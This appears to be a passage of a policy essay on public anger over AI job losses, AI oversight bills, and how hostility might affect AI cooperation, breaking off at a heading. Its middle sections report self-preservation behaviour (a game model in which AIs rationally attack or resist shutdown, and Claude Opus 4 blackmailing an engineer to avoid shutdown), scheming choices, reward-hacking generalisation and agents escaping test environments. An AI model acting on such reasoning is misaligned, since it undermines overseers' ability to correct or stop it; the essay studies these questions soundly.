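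The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new agency has written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The agency would then monitor advanced models throughout their life cycle, so the bill provides for inspection as well as a ban.

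*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines banned systems as those that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition could cause trouble because many people would say that some existing systems already meet it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Such penalties might deter reckless development, but they would also give a company that suspects its system is banned a strong reason not to test it, unless inspectors can run the test themselves.

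Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Public Citizen and three other groups sued in November, asking a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and cite recent cases in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. If the groups won, the systems already in use would still need supervision, but the lawsuit would not create an inspector.

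Jobs play a small part in the measures in the table. Only the data centre bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March gives them a large role. The bill would stop construction until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that its gains reached workers and that it did not raise utility prices (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). At the press conference, Ocasio-Cortez blamed AI for over 54,000 layoffs in 2025 (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). The superintelligence bill that Sanders announced in September is based on the risk of losing control of AI, and his announcement doesn't mention jobs.

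The FRONTIER Act went through a similar change. It grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Trahan promoted in June as an answer to threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce" (quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That draft included provisions on AI education and the workforce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Seven weeks later, she and her co-sponsors introduced only the part about overseeing advanced models, without the workforce provisions. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that pace fast for Congress on any subject.

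### Do campaigns against buildings displace inspection?

A data centre is easier to stop than a model because residents can see it and a council can refuse the permit. But halting construction doesn't test the models, and developers can keep improving them in existing data centres or build new data centres in another state. If campaigners, journalists and officials have limited time, working on permits leaves them less of it to examine what happens inside the companies.

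New York suggests that a state can regulate advanced AI and restrict data centres at the same time. Governor Hochul signed a law on the oversight of advanced AI in December 2025 and paused permits for large data centres seven months later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups this law with those of California and Illinois, which also deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The fight over data centres came too late to have prevented the oversight law, but it could still take attention away from enforcing it.

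The federal moratorium bill uses construction as leverage, much as the dockworkers used ships that had to unload. AI companies that need new data centres would have to accept safeguards to get them. This could produce better oversight than a separate inspection bill, which the companies could more easily resist. But the public might lose interest once construction stops, or a deal on electricity bills might satisfy most opponents and leave few people supporting the safeguards. Half of the opponents in Gallup's survey mentioned the use of resources, so such a deal might attract many of them.

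AI safety could also become one party's cause. In July, three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the first version of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By December, Obernolte had not joined the revised version, though Hashim and colleagues note that he and Trahan were still talking. By then, only one of the three inspection bills, the SAFE AI Act, had a Republican backer.

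Public hostility is only one possible reason for this. The first version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, as FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in force, so Republicans who wanted a single national rule would no longer get one. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, praised that bill partly because it left room for states to act.

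A further danger is that people who resent AI companies may also resent the officials who would supervise them. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that populist leaders and large technology firms both portray regulators and courts as obstacles, for different reasons. A movement that put such leaders in power might denounce AI billionaires while cutting the budget of the agency that inspects their models. The article describes a general pattern and doesn't show that opponents of AI have followed it. In the United States in 2026, many of these opponents were asking for a new agency.

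### The case that hostility produces oversight

AI companies have money and access to officials. People who want binding rules need some way to pressure officials to act, and voters' anger is one of the few they have. On this view, public hostility makes it possible to pass an inspection law.

The change in the federal bills gives this argument some support. In June and July, the leading proposals would have overridden parts of state law. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other safety and consumer groups sent Senate leaders a letter demanding binding standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They also argued that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones "at a moment of rising public concern". Democrats then won back Congress in an election in which data centres had become an issue. By early December, none of the three inspection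 bills overrode stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

Public demand for rules also extends well beyond people who want to stop AI. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails and 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Such distrust helps inspectors because it makes companies' voluntary promises less convincing.

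But more than public anger changed in 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking ability. The shift was most visible among Trump administration officials, who had dismissed concerns about AI's risks to national security for months. AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July, and companies disclosed many other incidents.

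The sponsors mostly give these reasons. In Representative Sara Jacobs's press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Don Beyer cites recent incidents and expert warnings, and Jacobs mentions Americans' concern about unchecked AI. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) also refers to experts and industry executives, and favours independent monitors inside the companies. Politicians rarely admit that they are responding to angry voters, so these explanations don't rule out that motive, but they do make it unlikely that anger about jobs was the main cause.

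The incidents and the anger probably worked together. An escape from a test environment gives legislators something specific to prevent, and a worried public makes such an incident risky to ignore. Nobody can say how far the bills would have got with only one of the two. The bills haven't got very far yet. In mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the floor of the House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and none of the measures in the table is law. The laws in California and New York date from late 2025, before most of the growth in organised opposition, so that growth can't have caused them.

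Without a new law, the federal government has also demanded inspection. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If the companies comply, auditors will start work before Congress votes on any of the bills.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe's dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops shows how public hostility can affect safety checks over decades. Many Europeans opposed the crops because they distrusted food regulators after the "mad cow" scandal of 1996, worried about wildlife, or objected to the power of seed companies such as Monsanto. The opposition had little to do with lost jobs, but some small farmers feared becoming dependent on the seed companies, which was closer to a complaint about who gains and who loses.

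The European Union (EU) approved several GM crops in the 1990s but stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. No law imposed the halt, which ended in May 2004 when the European Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn called Bt11.

Legislators rewrote the rules in the years in between. A 2001 directive required companies to assess indirect and long-term effects on the environment, monitor a crop after approval, and apply for renewal after no more than ten years. Two regulations in 2003 gave the scientific assessment of GM food and animal feed to the new European Food Safety Authority and required labels on products with GM ingredients, except for accidental traces below 0.9%. These changes fit the rival view, since a hostile public got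 stricter and more independent checks.

Hostility also led to better experiments. Between 1999 and 2003, the British government compared wildlife in fields of genetically modified (GM) and conventional crops, in one of the largest ecological trials of its kind. Fields of GM beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds and seeds for insects and birds to live on than conventional fields, while fields of GM maize had more. The researchers traced the differences to the weedkillers farmers used with each crop, not to the genetic modification itself.

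Opponents attacked some of the same trials. In July 1999, Greenpeace activists cut down GM maize in a Norfolk field, and a jury later acquitted them. In 2010, activists in Colmar, France, tore up vines in a publicly funded test of virus resistance, although the research institute had planned it with a local committee. In a 2012 article, the biologist Marcel Kuntz counted about 80 acts of destruction against academic or government GM experiments in Europe. Applications for field trials fell by about three-quarters in the years after 1998, according to a report for the European Commission. Vandalism explains only part of the decline, because companies also had less reason to test crops they didn't expect to sell.

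The new checks also had less influence on decisions than their designers had hoped. The Food Safety Authority often found a crop safe, but national governments could not agree to approve it and left the choice to the Commission. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban farmers from growing an approved GM crop without giving a safety reason, and more than half have done so.

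EU farmers now grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. Yet Europe imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya products a year, much of it GM and largely for animal feed. Europeans therefore kept using the technology while production and much of the research happened elsewhere.

The comparison with AI supports parts of both views. Public hostility produced an inspection system that has lasted more than 20 years, but it also reduced the number of experiments and made inspectors' findings matter less. A country that banned data centres could end up in a similar position if its citizens used AI systems that run abroad. Inspecting those systems would be harder than testing a shipload of soya, because a foreign company can change its model without anything crossing a border. But AI could also pose dangers that GM crops didn't, such as escaping from its developers and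 breaking into government databases, so a halt that delayed a dangerous AI system might be worth much more than one that delayed a fairly safe crop.

### Leicht on the choice facing safety advocates

If AI begins to destroy many jobs, AI safety campaigners will have to decide how to respond to the public's anger. Leicht described this problem in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, soon after OpenAI released two early AI agents, Operator and Deep Research, in early 2025. He argued that once a political issue involves jobs, they tend to dominate it, because people notice when they or their neighbours lose work, they vote on it, and parties already know how to campaign on it. Arguments about future catastrophes would then struggle to get headlines and legislators' time.

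Safety advocates could ally with workers and industries that AI threatens. Both groups might support slower development, the workers to keep their jobs and the advocates to gain time for research. Advocates have already sought the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for SB 1047, a California safety bill. Leicht warns that officials who favour technology will then see safety as a cover for stopping it.

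AI safety advocates could instead side with the people building AI, since many advocates also believe that AI could bring enormous benefits if someone makes it safe. This would appeal to the technology executives who were then influential in Washington. But if voters turned against those executives, the next government might also reject the advocates' safety policies.

Or they could stay neutral and offer technical proposals to both sides. This avoids a partisan label, but perhaps neither party will back a proposal that doesn't help it win votes, and Leicht thinks costly measures such as a slowdown need real political support. Neutrality is also hard to maintain, because a few organisations that take sides can make the whole movement look partisan.

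He also expected conflict on the right. Trump's coalition included both voters who care about jobs and technology executives who want AI to advance quickly, and the two groups had already quarrelled over visas for skilled foreign workers. If the coalition splits over AI, safety advocates could find allies among Republicans who want to protect workers, and the issue might not become a left-wing cause.

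He expected jobs to push out safety, but in 2026 safety has pushed jobs out of the leading federal bills. However, he was describing politics after visible job losses, which have not happened, with unemployment at 4.0%. The signatories of the September letter also found an option between his first and third. AI safety groups joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies in asking for inspection, without mentioning jobs.

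That coalition may be hard to keep together if layoffs spread, because its members would disagree about slowing automation. They would disagree less about measures that serve both workers and inspectors, such as the dockworkers' right to an independent audit and legal protection for employees who report faults. The September letter lists whistleblower protection among the measures that deserve Congress's attention, but not among its minimum demands.

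## Could human hostility make AI systems less cooperative?

Oversight needs some cooperation from AI systems as well as from people. If people are hostile, an AI system that plans ahead might expect its overseers to shut it down, and resist them. Models trained on the angry or frightening things people write about AI might also learn to behave badly.

### Why each side might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider a future AI system that is about as capable as people, plans strategically and has goals that partly conflict with its owner's. The law treats such a system as property, and the owner has a strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, because a system that shares 80% of the owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist, since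 it can't pursue its goals once someone has switched it off or changed them. The police and the government would probably take the owner's side, so the system has a reason to disable them too.

Salib and Goldstein reduce this conflict to a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", who can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. An AI attack means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs show how well each player achieves its goals:

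| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs ignore humans, humans get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the AIs. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. Humans therefore do better to attack in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the AIs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

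Only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. That order depends on the assumption that attacking a peaceful opponent brings a large gain. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other does. They also limit the model to systems of moderate power. People can reliably switch off weak systems, among which Salib and Goldstein include GPT-4. An extremely powerful system would have nothing to fear or gain from people.

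In this game, humans and AIs attack each other even without hatred. Humans attack because a system with better goals would be worth more, and AIs attack because a shutdown would end their work. Since attacking is already the best move for both, public hostility can't make the outcome worse. Hostility matters only when the players have a peaceful option worth choosing.

### How trade could change the game

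Threatening AIs with punishment would not create such an option, because they already expect the worst. A promise not to delete them might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans keep the AIs at work but treat them well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to the AIs and leaves humans with 3,500. The AIs prefer this to a war worth 1,000, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep 3,000. Humans would also give something up for as long as they kept the promise, so the AIs have reason to doubt that it would last.

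Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully harm them. Companies already have these rights. A court could enforce a small trade, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time. It couldn't enforce a contract not to go to war, because the winner could close the courts. Property rights would let the AI system keep what it earned. The right to sue, called a tort right, would stop people from extorting better terms by threatening to destroy the system.

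Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained from an attack.

This calculation gives distant gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that giving them less weight would generally just mean that more trades were needed, which is too optimistic. If each trade counts for a fraction *w* of the one before it, trading forever is worth

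3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)

This is more than 5,000 only if *w* is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough. With one trade a day, a gain a year from now would have to count for at least 80% as much as a gain today. Larger trades would make peace much easier. If each trade were worth 300, *w* would only have to be above 0.94.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even valuable trade doesn't guarantee peace, because each side still does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. For example, if peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AIs in total, they get 6,000 from trading when humans are peaceful and nothing when humans attack. If the AIs attack, they get 5,000 when humans are peaceful and 1,000 when humans attack too. Trading is the better choice only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that humans will be peaceful. If trade were worth 10,000, a one-in-six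 chance would be enough. A public that kept demanding the destruction of AI systems could lower the AIs' estimate of that chance until attacking seemed better, especially if they had little to gain from trade.

Salib and Goldstein don't discuss public anger as a cause of such doubts, but they argue that uncertainty about the other side's plans makes this kind of game dangerous. They would grant the rights early, while people can still control AI systems easily, because giving up that advantage would be good evidence of peaceful intentions.

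Wealth could also make an AI system more dangerous, for example by letting it buy weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would ban such purchases and would not give AIs the right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. They argue that the rights they would grant would make conflict less likely on balance, but accept that those rights could make it worse if a system used the years of peace to become too strong to stop.

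The argument also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to take the energy and let people starve.

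### What happens if some people gain little

Treating humanity as one player follows a common practice in models of war, which treat each country as one player. But a country's payoff can hide large losses for some of its people. In the earlier example, the office gained $3 million a year from its AI service while the 80 clerks lost $1.2 million.

A standard repeated game shows how unequal shares could weaken cooperation. The following illustration is not from Salib and Goldstein, although it borrows the payoffs they use for a trade without an enforceable contract. In each round, cheating a cooperative partner pays 5, cooperating with each other pays 3, and conflict pays 1. Suppose that cheating once leads to conflict in every later round. If the next round counts for a fraction *w* of the present one, cooperation is at least as good as cheating when

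3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Now suppose one group's share of the gains is smaller, so that it gets only 2 from cooperation. The threshold rises to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. For a group whose *w* is 0.6, cheating is worth 6.5 in total. Cooperation is worth 7.5 with the full share but only 5 with the reduced one, so the loss of income would lead the group to cheat instead of cooperate. If the group got no more from cooperation than from conflict, even people who cared greatly about the future would have no reason to cooperate. People who can't pay this month's rent may also give the future less weight, which would make them even less likely to cooperate.

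These numbers probably exaggerate the danger from a small group. The clerks could not seize a payoff of 5 by turning on AI systems. At most they could damage a few of them or vote to take away their rights. If cheating paid them only 2.5, the threshold would be 0.33 even with the reduced share. But a small group could cause trouble without winning anything, since its attacks could convince AI systems that humans in general would not be peaceful.

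People who have lost work to AI might also see property rights for AI systems as a further loss. With the proposed rights, an AI system that took over a clerk's work could earn money, outbid her for things she needs and sue her. Rights meant to make AI systems more peaceful could therefore make people more hostile to them.

Salib and Goldstein recognise that rapid change leaves people behind, and mention the American jobs that moved to China in the early 2000s. But they ask only whether people can learn new work quickly enough, not whether those people would vote to repeal AI systems' rights. Some US states have already passed laws against AI personhood, which would presumably make such rights harder to grant.

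Salib and Goldstein do give some reason to think the rights could survive even if AIs can't vote. Foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship often can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would end a profitable relationship. But in another of their examples, the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, even though this damaged the country's trade. A profitable relationship offers less protection if the people in power don't share the profits, or want something else more.

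Evidence from human conflicts also suggests that personal gains matter. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The participants had a personal stake in good relations, which a clerk displaced by AI might not have.

### What models learn from text about AI

Human hostility could affect even a model that never reasons about war or trade. Language models first learn by predicting huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and developers then train them to be helpful and safe. If much of the pretraining text describes AI systems that deceive people, a model might learn that AI systems behave this way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

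Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models on data that differed only in its coverage of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was far smaller than the leading commercial systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

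The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios but not the rest. Before any safety training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| What the model read | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
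|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra examples of bad behaviour had a small effect, and only in scenarios that resembled them. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so this result doesn't show that the negative text was the cause. Examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect.

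After safety training, however, the model that had read extra examples of bad behaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only late in pretraining, some of the harm persisted. They trained each version only once, and a choice between two written answers is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task.

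A commercial model provides more realistic evidence. In a 2025 test with a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down (Nolan, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, 2025). Anthropic researchers later concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible, since it had mostly covered conversations, not tasks in which the model acts on its own (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

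Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the company's principles and on stories about admirable AI systems. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This shows that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the problem, since the researchers did not train a model without science fiction in its training data.

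Training on conversations in which the model advised a person on an ethical dilemma worked even better, reducing misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test that produced the blackmail. The zero is weaker evidence for the first of these models, Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. The slightly older Sonnet 4.5, also trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

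Models can also become misaligned without reading anything hostile. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training GPT-4o to give bad advice on a narrow subject, such as car maintenance, made it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found a similar effect from training on harmless but incorrect answers, and the effect was stronger when the model was more confident that the answers were wrong. After one kind of harmful training, only 200 good examples were needed to suppress the misbehaviour.

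A model's associations with an action also seem to affect its behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks began to misbehave more widely. When the researchers used documents to break the association between this cheating and bad character, the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

None of these experiments tested the effect of human hostility over jobs. The invented documents described what AI systems do, whereas a dismissed clerk's angry post describes how she feels about them. A model might learn from thousands of such posts that humans and AI systems are enemies, but it might equally learn that people want AI kept under close control, which is compatible with accepting oversight. Even if the posts did harm, developers could add examples of good behaviour to the training data. In the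 experiment by Tice and colleagues, this lowered average scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Resistance without hostility

An AI system can resist people without regarding them as enemies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that staying in operation or gaining resources may help a system complete its task, even if it doesn't value either for its own sake. For example, an agent switched off halfway through booking a trip can't finish the booking. They add that a capable system won't necessarily resist, since much depends on its goals and the limits on what it can do.

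In the blackmail test, for example, Kutasov and colleagues quote a typical piece of reasoning from a model instructed to serve American interests. Its reasoning was that a shutdown would stop it from doing so, with no sign of resentment toward the engineer or people in general. Better training changed that reasoning, but a friendlier public probably would not have.

Developers can also train models to accept correction whatever the public thinks of AI. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, the company asks Claude to generally put safety ahead of its other ethical values for now. Safety here includes supporting Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct the model. Anthropic's reason is that training may leave a model with flawed values that it is unaware of, so people need to be able to correct them. Claude may still disagree, but should do so through channels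 its overseers would accept.

However, Claude does not have to support correction by someone who has stolen the model, or by a group inside Anthropic that bypasses the company's official procedures. These exceptions depend on who has legitimate authority, not on how kindly people treat AI systems. Strict rules that angry voters won through their legislature would still count as legitimate, because the company has to obey the law.

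A commenter in the online discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports a view that this approach is risky, because training a model to have long-term goals makes it more likely to undermine oversight for the greater good. On this view, it would be safer to train the model simply to follow instructions. Public hostility might then matter more for a model with broad ideals, because it could decide that angry people were likely to make bad decisions about AI. This is speculation, but training has not fully instilled the intended character. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when asked what "Claude" believes and what it believes itself.

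No study yet shows that public anger has made a deployed model less cooperative, and the effect would be hard to detect. Developers change both the data and the training methods between models, so a decline in cooperation after a wave of anger could have many causes. An experiment could isolate the effect by training two otherwise identical models, adding angry posts about AI and jobs to one model's data and equally angry posts about landlords to the other's. Researchers could then test whether the models differ in how honestly they report their own mistakes and how readily they accept being shut down.

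## Which policies could reduce the conflict?

Governments can respond to people's losses from AI by paying compensation, slowing the technology down or suppressing protest. A policy is more likely to reduce the conflict if it reaches the people who lose and gives them a say in decisions about their work. A small payment to every citizen would do little for the 80 dismissed clerks, and they might resent even a large payment if their former employer alone had set the terms. Nobody can yet observe how compensation for losses from AI affects politics, so the best evidence comes from workers who lost their jobs to imports and people whose benefits a government cut.

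### Aid for Americans who lost jobs to imports

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to give retraining and extra income support to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. A union, a state agency or any three workers could file a petition, and an investigator at the Department of Labor decided whether trade had caused the job losses.

*Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) used these petitions to test whether layoffs changed votes. It matched 22,287 petitions from 1996 to 2004, covering about 2.1 million employees, with election results in 3,111 counties, according to *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase with 'off-shoring'* (2011). In 2004, President George W. Bush lost about one vote for every seven jobs lost to foreign competition. The loss was 0.2 percentage points nationally but more than 4 points in the hardest-hit counties. Good Authority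 reports that in Wisconsin the effect was larger than the swing needed to change the state's result.

Bush lost less support in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for aid. This suggests that compensation reduces anger, but the government did not approve petitions for aid at random, so the areas may have differed in other ways. Similarly, Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, found fewer requests for protection from imports in counties with more successful petitions. If people respond to AI in the same way, compensation could reduce demands to restrict it.

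Aid can also backfire. Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, studied the programme between 1990 and 2007 and found that it hurt incumbent politicians in areas that trade had barely affected. They argue that voters there learned from the payments that trade eliminates jobs. Payments labelled as compensation for AI might likewise alarm people in places where few had seen AI as a threat.

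Slow payments did further damage. The law gave investigators 40 days to decide, but in 2009 they took 153 days on average. A clerk who had earned $50,000 a year would have lost about $21,000 in wages in that time, though unemployment insurance would have replaced some of it. Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, used the near-random assignment of petitions to investigators, some of whom were habitually slower than others, to measure the political effect. Counties that happened to get slow investigators gave Donald Trump a larger share of the vote in 2016.

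This effect was stronger where unions were more active. In surveys, union members in areas with slow investigators trusted the government less, but other workers did not. Balcazar and Lee think union members heard about the delays from one another. Unions give workers a say, but they also help workers notice when a government breaks its promises.

The programme often failed to reach people. The government approved no petitions in the programme's first seven years. Even after Congress relaxed the rules in 1974, workers qualified only if an investigator agreed that trade had caused their job loss. The programme stopped accepting new petitions in July 2022.

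### Benefit cuts and the vote to leave the European Union

Britain provides evidence on the opposite policy, taking compensation away. From 2010, a coalition led by the Conservative Party cut welfare benefits and grants to local government. Local spending per person fell by 23.4% in real terms within five years. The cuts ranged from 6.2% to 46.3% across districts and were deepest in the poorest ones.

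Fetzer (2018), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, compared districts' support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP) before and after the cuts, using official estimates of how much each district would lose. UKIP campaigned to leave the European Union. In a district with average cuts, its vote share was 3.58 percentage points higher in the 2014 European elections than it would have been without the cuts, and 11.62 points higher in the last local elections before the 2016 referendum.

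He also followed individuals in a survey of about 40,000 households. People became more likely to support UKIP when a cut affected them, for example when the government reduced housing benefit for tenants it judged to have a spare bedroom. They also became more likely to say they had no influence on government policy and that officials did not care about them. Losing money seems to have made them feel less represented, so a policy that changes people's incomes may also affect whether they think they have a say.

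Fetzer estimated that without the cuts, support for leaving could have been up to 9.51 points lower. His policy brief, *Austerity caused Brexit*, gives a figure of at least 6 points. A fall of about two points would have reversed the result. These estimates assume that the link between UKIP votes and votes to leave would have been the same without the cuts, which nobody can check. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Fetzer 2019) says more cautiously that Remain could have won. The effect on UKIP's support is much better established than the effect on the referendum.

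People may also react more strongly to losing a benefit than to gaining one, so a new payment might not win back as many voters as the British cuts drove away. The British results also show that people can direct their anger at a target that did not cause their loss, since the British government chose these cuts and the European Union did not impose them.

Money may also fail to calm people because they value work for more than its pay. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why workers displaced by technology turn to right-wing populists even in countries that compensate them, and explores whether the answer lies in what work provides besides pay. A former clerk who receives a generous payment may still miss her colleagues, her routine and the respect that came with her skill. Compensation that helps her into another good job may therefore do more to calm her than a cheque of the same value.

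### Adjustment assistance, wage insurance and shorter hours

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) set out nine groups of policy ideas, which the company said were not necessarily its own positions. One is Automation Adjustment Assistance, a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for people whose work AI takes over. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, who outlined the scheme, suggested starting with about $700 million a year and adjusting the budget as displacement grew or shrank.

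US employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. The initial budget would provide about $4,900 per job cut, a third of what each of the 80 clerks loses every year. As with TAA, some people would also struggle to prove what caused their loss. The clerks could easily show that AI had replaced them, but a young applicant with 200 unanswered applications could not prove that AI was to blame, and neither could someone whose employer lost customers to a rival that used AI.

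General programmes avoid this problem because officials don't need to establish why someone lost a job. Anthropic (2026) proposed several, including wage insurance, which temporarily pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. If it covered half the gap, each clerk would receive $7,500 a year. The total for 80 clerks would be $600,000, a fifth of what their former employer gains. One US study found that wage insurance got people back to work and paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

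Wage insurance suits the clerks well because they found work at lower pay, but it would not help someone who has never had a job. Anthropic's June framework would offer monthly payments to new workers who can't find a job, but only in its plan for unemployment of around 10%. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, so the young people who seem to have lost most so far would not get these payments unless unemployment rose much higher.

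The framework's earlier measure for them is an investment account. The US government already offers $1,000 towards such accounts for children born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would extend the accounts to all working-age adults, starting with groups such as young people entering the workforce, and would let companies or governments fund them partly with shares in AI firms. The company acknowledges that the accounts would grow slowly and wouldn't cushion near-term losses.

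OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposes a public wealth fund, a safety net that expands automatically and trials of a 32-hour working week, according to The Next Web (2026). Sam Altman called the plan a starting point.

A shorter week spreads the remaining work among more people, but it can't replace work that has disappeared. After the office dismisses 80 of its 100 clerks, the other 20 work 800 hours a week in total. If each worked 32 hours instead of 40, the office would need 25 clerks, saving only five of the 80 jobs. With weekly pay unchanged, each hour would also cost the office 25% more, which would give it another reason to automate. A shorter week works less well where AI replaces most of a department than where it makes everyone somewhat more productive.

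### How a public wealth fund would work

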